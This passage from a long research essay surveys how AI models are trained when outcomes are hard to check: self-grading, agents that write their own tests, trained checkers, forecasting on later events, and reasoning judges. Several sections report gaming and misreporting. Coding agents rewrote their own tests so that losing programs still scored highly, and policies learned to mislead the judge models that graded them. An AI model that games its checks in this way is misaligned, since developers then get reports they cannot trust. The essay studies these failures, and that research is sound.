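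Qi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum level of ability to improve itself, about 30 per cent accuracy on these puzzles. They tested only three sizes of model from one family, too few to locate the threshold precisely, and they cite other work in which models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters improved. The finding is encouraging for self-grading because models keep getting better, but the puzzles have definite answers. When the 4-billion-parameter model trained on varied questions that included proofs and open-ended science problems, its score rose by only 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on another, and did not improve on a third.

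Repeating the process brought smaller and smaller gains. Three rounds of self-grading took the 4-billion-parameter model to 44.1 per cent, while two rounds of self-grading followed by one with the true answers took it to 52.6 per cent. Self-grading also made the model more likely to solve a puzzle on its first try but did not much change how many puzzles it could solve in 32 tries, as one would expect from sharpening.

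In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) offer a simple explanation of why the gains run out. They assume that the gap between a model's solving and checking abilities drives improvement in both, and that solving improves faster. Suppose solving starts 10 points behind checking and improves twice as fast. Once solving has gained 20 points and checking has gained 10, the two are level and improvement stops. In their equations, the gap shrinks exponentially towards a limit, which need not be zero, and a larger starting gap allows a larger total gain.

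They assumed this relationship instead of deriving it from how networks learn, though the curves fit their training runs well. They also measured ability by how uncertain the model is about its answers. A model that became confidently wrong would count as improving, so the theory cannot predict the collapse that He and colleagues observed.

### Agents that write their own tests

Models also grade themselves when they work as agents, without any change to their weights. A programmer who asks an agent to improve software often asks it to write the tests as well. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each agent could rewrite both its program and the tests it used to judge that program. The researchers then measured the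 final programs in games the agents could not see.

In all 35 combinations of model and game, the agent's final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests. In 15 of those combinations, the program played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's programs scored 1.00 on its own tests in all five games, but its Pong program lost by 21 points, the maximum. Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and later overwrote it, and their tests changed to suit the new program.

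The hidden games also differed from the ones in the agents' tests. For example, they sometimes repeated the previous move. Some of the failure may therefore come from testing under the wrong conditions, which is also a common fault in business plans. The furniture maker could judge its expansion abroad by its sales at home and miss how the foreign market differs.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules to improve an agent's tests in Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against bricks. One rule let the agent change its tests only by making them stricter, though a stricter test can still measure the wrong thing. The other required the agent's program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of the six models did worse than with no rule.

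They then added a hidden audit that compared each new program with the current one. The agent saw only whether the audit had accepted the change. All six models improved, and Gemini-3-Flash's average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Revealing the audit's scores to the agent removed some or all of the benefit for most models.

Only part of this gain came from the outside check. In a smaller comparison of four models with equal numbers of proposed changes, the average score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the audit. It was 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep the previous version, so most of the benefit came from being able to undo changes. But in the larger comparison, three of the five models did no better with this arrangement than with no protection. With only three runs per model and large differences between runs, it is hard to say how dependable self-written tests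 are when an agent can undo its changes.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any test that an agent writes for itself. If good and bad changes produce nearly the same evidence for the agent, no rule based on that evidence can both accept most good changes and reject most bad ones. The test's J can be no higher than the difference between the evidence from good changes and the evidence from bad ones. Asking the agent to think harder about the same evidence does not raise this limit, but giving it new evidence might.

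### Learning to find errors from a reference solution

A model can also miss an error that it has the knowledge to find. Models sometimes correct a mistake in a user's text but miss the same mistake in their own. Researchers call this the self-correction blind spot. Greenblatt had a similar experience with a model that reported finishing a task but, when asked directly, said it had not. Such cases suggest that training could improve self-checking without first teaching the model more about the subject.

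Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found a way to do this. They noticed that a model which cannot find the flaw in its own solution can often find it when it also sees a correct solution, because comparing two solutions is easier than solving the problem. Their method turns this into training:

1. The model attempts a hard problem.
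2. An informed copy of the model sees the attempt and the reference solution. It accepts or rejects the attempt and explains any flaw.
3. A second copy, the checker, sees only the attempt and writes its own verdict and explanation.
4. Training moves the checker's token probabilities towards those of the informed copy. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts.

After training, the checker works without reference solutions. It reads an attempt and either accepts it or sends back comments, and the original model revises its work for up to 20 rounds.

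Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems the model solved less than a fifth of the time. With an untrained checker, accuracy soon stopped rising, at 20.6 per cent, while a specially trained checker raised it to 27.4 per cent. On problems the model had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, accuracy with the trained checker was 5.5 per cent, up to twice the result with an untrained one. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 17.8 per cent without a checker on the first set and 2.7 per cent on the second.

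The gains in science were larger. The researchers trained a checker in the same way on questions from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science.

| Qwen3-8B on science questions | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Untrained checker | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Trained checker | 42.4% | 21.0% |

The checker's comments mattered as well as its verdicts. When Wu and Raghunathan supplied correct verdicts for the hard mathematics problems, adding the untrained checker's comments raised accuracy by 5.2 points over the verdicts alone. The trained checker's comments added another 3.2 points. Training the checker only to give correct verdicts helped very little.

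They also trained the model that writes the solutions, letting it revise its solutions using the checker's comments and rewarding it when its final answer was correct. They started from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the first attempt, before any comments, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on the hard problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the hardest. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for the same amount of training brought no gain.

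This is good evidence that a model can learn from errors it does not already recognise. The checker learned to find flaws it had missed, without a person or stronger model pointing them out. But the method still needs a reference solution for each training problem and a program that compares final answers with the correct ones.

One comparison suggests that the reference solutions matter less than the answer checks. When the model trained with comments from its own untrained checking, without seeing a reference solution, its first-attempt accuracy across both sets rose from 23.7 to 29.8 per cent. With the trained checker, it reached 31.2 per cent. The difference was larger after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 39.4 per cent with untrained checking and 43.3 per cent with the trained checker. In both versions, a program decided whether the final answer earned a reward, so neither relied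 on self-grading alone.

### Whether an outcome could serve as the reference

The furniture maker has no reference solution, but in a few years it will know how its foreign shops performed. Suppose rivals cut their prices by 15 per cent and the shops lost money. A model that reads the original memo alongside this history could probably find the sentence that assumed stable prices. Training could then teach a copy of the model that sees only the memo to raise the same objection. This would require only that the model itself can recognise the error in hindsight.

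Wu and Raghunathan do not test this. They leave open whether their method extends to other tasks that are easier to judge with a suitable reference, and they mention feedback from the environment as another possible signal. An outcome also differs from a reference solution in ways that could spoil the training.

A mathematical flaw is present in the attempt, so a good enough checker can find it without help. But a business may fail because of something nobody could have predicted, such as a fire at the main warehouse. The informed copy might still criticise the memo for relying on one warehouse. The checker would then learn to raise objections that only hindsight supports, and since it cannot know which disaster will follow, it might learn to raise them about every memo.

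Some of this would average out over many similar memos and outcomes. The checker isn't shown the outcome, so its best strategy is roughly to raise each objection as often as the informed copy does for memos of that kind. If price cuts ruined most plans that assumed stable prices, and warehouse fires ruined very few, the checker would learn to object mainly to the pricing assumption. A company with only one expansion and one outcome could not distinguish the common cause of failure from the rare one in this way.

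A reference solution is also correct, whereas an outcome shows only what happened under the plan the company chose. If the shops made money, the informed copy may approve a careless memo whose plan succeeded by luck. It also cannot tell from the accounts whether a rejected plan would have done better. An outcome could give the model evidence it lacked when it wrote the memo, but training would still depend on how well the model, or somebody else, interprets that evidence.

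## Using outcomes that arrive later as training labels

A memo's prediction that rivals will hold their prices can at first look as sensible as the opposite prediction. A year later, anyone with the rivals' price lists can see which was right. If the outcome can be used as the label in this way, the evaluator only has to recognise what happened, which takes far less skill than judging the prediction in advance.

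Forecasts suit this approach best because the model's prediction doesn't affect whether the event happens, so one outcome can score any number of forecasts. A plan's outcome, by contrast, shows only how that plan turned out, not how the alternatives would have.

### Training on forecasts

Developers don't have to wait for the future, because they can use questions that events have already settled:

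1. The developer picks a question, such as whether two companies completed a merger by a certain date.
2. The model sees only information published before a chosen cut-off.
3. The model makes several attempts, each ending in a probability.
4. The training program scores each probability against what happened.

The event must also fall after the end of the model's own training text, or the model might simply remember the answer.

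A common score is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose two attempts estimate the chance that rivals will cut prices within a year.

| Forecast | Score if rivals cut prices | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

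Lower scores are better, so the reward is the score with a minus sign. A model that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The rule rewards honest probabilities, but only on average. If the event's true chance is q, the average score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. On a single event, a worse forecast can score better. If the true chance is 70 per cent and the event happens, a forecast of 90 per cent beats one of 70 per cent. Over many such events, the 70 per cent forecast averages 0.21 and the 90 per cent forecast 0.25, because the 90 per cent forecast scores much worse when the event doesn't happen.

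The choice of training formula can undo this. Dividing by the standard deviation did not change which memos went up in the four-memo example, but with two forecasts in a group, it turns every result into +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, however large the difference. The bold forecast wins 70 per cent of the time, so training would favour it and make the model overconfident. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing.

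They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about news events, with four attempts at each. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. This also favours honest forecasts and penalises confident mistakes even more. They then tested the model on later events, using 500 questions generated in the same way and 293 people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

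| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27 per cent and halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size. However, the untrained model did hardly better than answering 50 per cent every time. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to be less confident, which is useful but different from understanding events better.

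Turtel and colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, and their paper links to the company's platform for generating such data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released the data and the trained model, which lets others check the result. Their questions resolved within days or weeks, so the experiment does not show that the method works for outcomes that take years.

A second language model read later news and decided whether each event had happened, and the researchers discarded questions it could not settle with confidence. Training still depended on an evaluator, but that evaluator did not need to be a good forecaster. This is the clearest case so far in which a modest evaluator can train a model to make forecasts that the evaluator could not have judged when they were made.

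### Attempts that wait for their reward

A developer can also train a model on events that have not happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in a daily cycle. At 20:00 it takes 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. The model searches the web and gives a probability for each question, and the system stores the whole attempt, including the searches. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards with the Brier rule, and updates the model.

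The main advantage over old questions is that the answers can't leak, because they don't exist yet. The model also learns what to search for, whereas Turtel and colleagues gave their model a fixed set of articles. Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days, and the models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. The models also got better at question types absent from training, such as predicting a price.

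But the agents could look up betting odds, so some may have learned to find and repeat the crowd's opinion. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that training can teach more than repeating the odds. They trained a model on more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and let it search only for material published before each question's cut-off. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. It did best relative to other models on questions where the betting crowd was undecided. Its overall lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was tiny, at 0.254 against 0.256 on 265 questions, but it cost about a twentieth as much to run.

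A one-day delay hardly matters, but attempts stored for five years would come from a version of the model that is long out of date. For forecasts, a developer can instead store the question, the information available at the time and the outcome, then have the current model make a new forecast.

That solution is limited by what the model has already read. A model whose training text runs to 2026 has probably read how events between 2021 and 2026 turned out, so it cannot make a real forecast as of 2021. A real five-year forecast needs a model whose knowledge stops at least five years before the outcome, and that model is out of date by the time the label arrives. Developers could train a new model on old text only, but it would lack the knowledge in newer text.

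The furniture maker could still use short-term forecasts by requiring every memo to give probabilities for events that will settle within months, such as a rival's price cut or the sales of the first shop. Training on the outcomes would improve the memos' predictions. It would not directly train the writer to make better recommendations, since a writer can forecast the market accurately and still recommend a poor response.

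### Citations as a verdict on research

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used the large public record of citations that papers received after publication to train a model to judge which research ideas would have more impact. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and a similar time, but one had significantly more citations. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and received a reward of 1 if it picked the more cited paper.

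On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6. An answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when the researchers swapped the order. On papers published in 2025, after the training period, accuracy was 83.1 per cent. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics, physics and other fields. The judge trained on citations also got better at predicting peer-review scores, so it had learned something broader than how often people cite a topic.

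The claim about long-term impact is weaker. The papers from 2025 had little time to gather citations, so the test on them measures early attention. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss papers whose importance becomes clear late. A model should learn the most from delayed outcomes in those cases.

They then used a smaller version of the judge as the evaluator for a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea:

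1. The policy writes a group of ideas for the same paper.
2. The judge compares every idea with every other.
3. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

Three other language models compared the trained policy's ideas with the untrained policy's, and at least two of the three preferred the trained policy's idea for 81.5 per cent of papers. When Tong and colleagues trained the same policy against a judge that had not been trained on citations, its ideas were preferred for 73.0 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on information about later outcomes. Training the judge on citations added about 8 points, or 12 points for papers published after the training period.

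Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The judge's training labels came from citations, but the idea generator's reward came from the judge rather than from real results, and language models also did the final evaluation. The judge was trained on papers that researchers had considered worth finishing, but it then graded ideas from a generator trained to get high scores from it. An idea could score well by resembling a well-cited paper and still fail in the laboratory.

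### Journal tiers as a verdict on research

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the author's contacts. They instead used the journal that accepted the work. Experts sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, and a model predicted the tier from a short pitch containing only the research question and its theoretical framing.

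In management, the training set had 4,479 pitches and the test set had 120 others, 30 from each tier. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members were also asked to rate the test pitches.

| Evaluator | Management pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, on average | 36.2% |
| Best frontier model | 38.8% |
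| Model trained to reason before answering | 40.3% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Best model trained directly on the tiers | 59.2% |

The best model had only 4 billion parameters. The highest accuracy in each of the eight fields ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. The trained models' confidence also helped indicate whether their predictions were right. They averaged 94.6 per cent accuracy on the tenth of predictions they were most confident about.

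In direct training, the model was shown a pitch and trained to produce the correct tier without an explanation. Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model that reasoned step by step before answering. It scored 40.3 per cent, while all four directly trained models scored between 55.0 and 59.2. Gong and colleagues suggest that such judgement is tacit, meaning that people can exercise it without being able to put it into words. But the comparison covers one reinforcement learning set-up in one field, and Tong and colleagues' judge, which reasoned before each answer, improved by 13 points.

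The gap between the model and the experts is easy to misread, partly because the model had seen thousands of pitches labeled with the correct tier, while the experts had only their own sense of what each tier meant. Each pitch received about three expert ratings, and the majority figure covers only the 89 pitches without a tie. The experts also often disagreed about the boundaries between tiers.

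A different test suggests that much of the gain comes from learning those boundaries. When models only had to say which of two management pitches came from the higher tier, a directly trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3 per cent of the time, against 78.7 for GPT-5.2 and 76.0 for GPT-4.1 without the training. The frontier models were evidently much better at ranking pitches than at sorting them into tiers. Since reinforcement learning mainly needs a ranking, the trained judge's practical advantage is smaller than the table suggests.

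All pitches from the same journal also get the same label. The management pitches came from only 19 journals, so a model that learned which subjects each journal tends to publish could often guess the tier without judging the idea. Gong and colleagues reply that, if so, untrained models would do better than chance, but training may be what teaches a model which subjects go with which tier. When they tested the management-trained GPT-4.1 on the other seven fields, it averaged 37.9 per cent, which is above chance but suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to management.

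Both studies treat the later opinion of researchers as the outcome. Combining many judgements cancels some random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a mistake that a whole field shares, such as physicists' former belief in the aether. Gong and colleagues suggest using similar records from grants, hiring and venture capital. The same caution would apply to any of those records that show who was chosen rather than what happened afterwards.

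### Checking ideas against later research

Checking whether other people later had the same idea is one way to get closer to an outcome. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a language model propose 200 research ideas from literature published before June 2023, then compared them with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. An idea scored well if it closely resembled a paper that was highly cited or had appeared at a leading conference.

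Half the ideas came from a system that searched the literature first. These averaged 0.297 on later impact, against 0.119 for the rest. A language model grader rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas from the searching system, those that the grader rated as more novel or more important tended to score lower on later impact. It gave high ratings to broad proposals for "holistic frameworks" that matched no actual paper. Tong and colleagues' idea generator relied on similar graders.

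The negative link with novelty partly results from how the score is defined, since an unusual idea is less likely to resemble what other people did. A brilliant idea that nobody pursued scores zero, as does a useless one. The model's training text also ran to December 2023, so it could have included six months of the papers the model was supposed to predict. Jiang's main example of a successful match, an image-generation method called IP-Adapter, came out in August 2023. This overlap may not explain the difference between the two sets of ideas, since the same model produced both, but it makes the scores weak evidence that the model predicted any later work.

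Later evidence can also help a model diagnose its own mistakes, as the furniture maker might hope to do with its old memos. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried this mainly with proposals in quantum research:

1. A student model judges proposals using only what was known when somebody wrote them.
2. A teacher model sees the student's failures and the later evidence, and rewrites the student's written criteria, rules and notes.
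3. The system rejects revisions that give away the outcome.
4. It keeps a revision only if the student then does better on other proposals.

The last two steps are meant to keep a checker from learning objections that only hindsight supports. For example, a rule about one unlucky warehouse fire should not help with other proposals, so the system should discard it.

In one comparison, the student picked the better of two proposals 56.7 per cent of the time before any revision, 53.3 per cent after the teacher revised the rules without later evidence, and 66.7 per cent after the teacher revised them with it. The later evidence seems to have made the difference, but the test was probably small. Every score that Fan and colleagues report for this task is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 pairs, so the gap between the two revisions would be four pairs. Language models that had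 seen the later evidence also decided which answers counted as correct. The result therefore shows that a model can pass on what it concludes in hindsight, but not whether those conclusions are right.

### What the records leave out

Real companies and laboratories collect outcomes under conditions that can mislead a model, even when each outcome is accurate.

The most basic problem is that they see outcomes only for the choices they made. Suppose the furniture maker considers 100 sites abroad. Half are on busy streets, and half have an excellent manager available, independently of the street. The furniture maker opens a shop wherever it finds at least one of these advantages. The table gives the chance that a shop succeeds.

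| | Excellent manager | Ordinary manager |
|---|---|---|
| Busy street | 90% | 60% |
| Quiet street | 60% | 20%, but the company never opens these |

Across all the sites, a busy street raises the average chance of success from 40 to 75 per cent. But among the shops that opened, the rise is only from 60 to 75 per cent, because every shop on a quiet street had an excellent manager. If the records omit the managers' quality, a model trained on them would underestimate the effect of a busy street by more than half. More records of the same kind would not correct this. The company would have to record the managers' quality, open some shops at random or find a credible way to simulate the missing outcomes.

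Online companies face a version of this problem even though they run thousands of randomised experiments. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Teams usually stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large in either direction, so long-running experiments tend to have moderate effects. They therefore provide little evidence about what would follow from an unusually good or bad change.

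Unfinished cases cause a different distortion. If the furniture maker counts a shop as a success after three profitable years and as a failure when it closes, every finished case two years after the first openings is a failure. FutureWorld discarded all questions that had no answer available when it checked, an average of 35.65 per cent. Some sources were slow to publish, but some events had been postponed or cancelled, and dropping those could teach a model that events usually go ahead on schedule. Han and colleagues list the loss of late answers as a limitation. A better system would keep checking and would treat "still open after two years" as information about the case.

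Fame can affect an outcome as much as quality does. A paper from a well-known laboratory gets more readers and therefore more citations. To test this effect, Tong and colleagues used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. Training still improved both models, by 8 to 12 points across this test and another that matched papers by topic, so the models had learned more than which names attract citations. But two papers by the same person can appear in different journals, and a prestigious journal can bring citations by itself. The journal therefore still influences the label, even when its name is hidden from the model.

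Conditions can also change while people wait for outcomes. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. It scored 46.7 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on recent articles, and it predicted the top tier about 50 per cent more often than it should have. They conclude that the standard for the top journals had risen, though the older training set was also a quarter smaller. A lesson about foreign shops could go out of date in the same way after a new tariff or the arrival of an online competitor.

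Finally, by the time a result arrives, other people or models may have changed the system that produced it. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long experiments test a feature that engineers keep revising, so the final result comes from a series of versions. If one model advises the furniture maker in 2026 and its successor advises it in 2028, the company can't tell from its 2031 profits alone which advice was good. It would also need a record of what each model recommended, what information each model had, and what the company then did.

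### Predicting a late outcome from early signs

Some of this waiting may be unnecessary if early measurements predict the late outcome well. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They need two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who received a treatment and what happened soon afterwards. The other is an older set of records that links the same early measurements to the late outcome. The surrogate index is the average late outcome, in the older records, of people with given early measurements S and starting characteristics X:

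surrogate index = E[late outcome | S, X]

The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the people who received the treatment and those who did not.

Suppose a school runs an experiment with smaller classes and wants to know the effect on graduation. The smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 0.3. The predicted effect is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points, and the school can calculate it years before any of the pupils graduate.

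The key condition, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. Once the scores are known, class size must give no further information about who will graduate. The condition fails if pupils in small classes also learn persistence, which helps them graduate but does not appear in their scores. The experiment must also compare similar groups, and the link between early and late results must be the same in both data sets. Athey and colleagues note that surrogacy cannot be tested with these data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

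They tested the method on a job-training programme in California, where the late outcomes were already known. They used records from three other places to predict the programme's nine-year effect in Riverside from employment in the first year and a half. The prediction was close to the effect measured from the actual outcomes, and its standard error was 35 per cent smaller. An early index can be more precise than the late outcome because it leaves out much of the luck that comes later. For example, a warehouse fire in the fourth year would not change an index based on the furniture maker's first six months.

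A training program could therefore use the index as a reward. The closest test is *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, a 2020 study of how to choose actions for individual customers by their effect on 18-month revenue. After the first month, effects estimated from the index were indistinguishable from the real ones. Choosing actions by revenue in the first one to six months, without converting it into a long-term prediction, did not detectably beat the existing practice. Choosing by the index gave results similar to choosing by the true outcome, but Sigerson and colleagues caution that they had too little data to rule out a real difference.

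Early measurements can also be misleading. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls. Removing the controls against clickbait and low-quality advertising sites had the biggest effects. The group was more active than other users by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Choosing a feed based on an index of the first month's activity would therefore have favored clickbait. Presumably the users gradually lost trust in the feed, which their early clicks did not reflect.

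Hidden causes can produce the same reversal. Someone with a lot of free time may use a service heavily this month and still be using it next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that old records then exaggerate the benefit of raising early use, because free time caused part of the link between early and later use. This can happen even if a change affects the later outcome only through the early measurements.

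Such reversals seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. The experts at the workshop also thought that published accounts overstate how common reversals are, because reversals make interesting reading. But two months is short compared with the life of a business strategy, and most of these tests concern modest changes to an existing service. The experts expected simple early measures to work less well for new products and radical changes, which are closer to the furniture maker's situation.

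Training adds a further danger because a policy searches for whatever raises the index. One expert at the workshop described how human designers can cause the same problem. Past experiments might show that people who use a service on the seventh day tend to stay for two months. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Seventh-day use would rise, but it would no longer predict staying as it had before. Similarly, a policy rewarded for predicted five-year profit could learn to recommend deep opening discounts, which fill the shops for six months but make customers unwilling to pay full price. The index would be an evaluator with an exploitable error, even if it had been accurate for every plan that people had written before.

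Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating an index requires at least some long experiments, and that learning one from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components. A platform that runs thousands of tests a year often has too few long ones. The furniture maker has one expansion, so it would have to learn from other companies' records and assume that early sales predicted later results in the same way for them.

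## Whether more reasoning makes a better judge

Few companies have enough past outcomes to train on, so most would need an evaluator that judges the work itself. A simple way to improve the evaluator is to have it reason in writing before it gives a score. Evaluators that reason usually do better on a fixed test, where the answers they grade never change, but they may still make errors that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

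### Similar agreement, different training results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without written reasoning on a broad mix of user requests:

1. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the reference judge. It reasoned about each of roughly 164,000 answers and gave it a score from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to give only the score. The reasoning judges first copied the reference judge's written reasoning as well, then practised with a reward for getting close to its score.
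3. Each small judge supplied the rewards for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The reference judge, which gave no rewards during that training, scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

The researchers measured how closely each small judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, while the reasoning judges with 8 and 4 billion parameters scored 89.3 and 85.9. A developer choosing by these scores would see little difference between the judges and might prefer the 14-billion-parameter judge to the 4-billion-parameter one.

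In training, the policies eventually earned close to the top score from whichever judge was grading them, but their scores from the reference judge varied with the training judge. With non-reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell. A larger non-reasoning judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and none of the penalties the researchers tried for drifting from the starting model prevented it either. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had earned these high scores by misleading the reference judge too.

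### When the truth is another model

The experiment used the reference judge as the truth, so it measured how highly that judge scored each policy's answers. A rising score could mean that the answers improved or that they exploited a weakness the small judge shares with the reference judge.

The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, so they may have acquired its weaknesses too. If so, a policy that learned to get undeserved high scores from a reasoning judge would also get them from the reference judge. A non-reasoning judge is more likely to have weaknesses that the reference judge doesn't share. The non-reasoning judges may therefore look worse partly because the reference judge could detect their failures more easily. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

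Adding a different model as a second check doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-4.1 also judged one of the misleading policies, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, on a public creative writing test. The policy beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90 per cent of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar problem in school mathematics, where the true answers are known. Training against a model's own verdicts raised the share of answers that model accepted from 72 to 94 per cent, while true accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55 per cent of the resulting errors.

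A study that uses another model's judgments as ground truth shows only what that model prefers. To show more, someone has to check a sample of the work in another way.

### What mattered in the reasoning

Liu and colleagues varied how the judges learned. The table shows how little the fixed test revealed about the outcome of training.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
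|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, copied short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Declined most among the three reasoning lengths |
| 8B, copied medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but mostly below the full version |
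| 4B, copied full reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, copied full reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Three of these judges had agreement scores of about 86 but led to quite different policies. The judge that learned its reasoning from scores alone had never seen how the reference judge reached a verdict, and the policies trained on it went wrong in much the same way as those trained on non-reasoning judges.

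The written criteria were a less demanding attempt to pass on the reference judge's thinking. For each request, the reference judge listed what a good answer should contain, and the non-reasoning judge used that list both while learning and while grading. Its agreement rose to the highest level in the table, but the policies still learned to exploit this judge. Criteria specify what to look for, but they may not show how the reference judge weighs an unusual answer.

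An ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring, without training on the reference judge's verdicts, also produced only limited improvement. The overall pattern is what we would expect if copying a judge's reasoning passes on its way of judging, including its faults.

Liu and colleagues also tried judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. The reasoning version matched the reference judge's choice 94.8 per cent of the time and the non-reasoning version 90.0 per cent, and training with the reasoning version again gave better results. Comparing answers made training take about six times as long. The policy trained with the reasoning version also misled its judges.

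### A later study with the opposite ranking

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar experiment on short stories. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, and it agreed with the votes 79 per cent of the time. They trained smaller judges on its choices. The policies then wrote pairs of stories and were trained to make the story the small judge preferred more likely and the other less likely.

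The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the non-reasoning judges trained policies with higher peak ratings from the reference judge. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when it was 79.2 per cent accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3 per cent.

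The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge gave no reasoning, so their reasoning judges learned from its verdicts alone, as one of Liu and colleagues' unsuccessful judges did. In both studies, the judges that did best worked most like the reference judge. Liu and colleagues' best judges copied the reference judge's reasoning, while Raychev and colleagues' best judges answered directly, as their reference judge did. Raychev and colleagues mention this similarity as a possible reason for their result but did not test it.

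A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the story from the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge in 42 cases, close to an even split. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the best version of such a policy had the same opening line. The ratings evidently did not fully measure good writing.

### Tests with known answers

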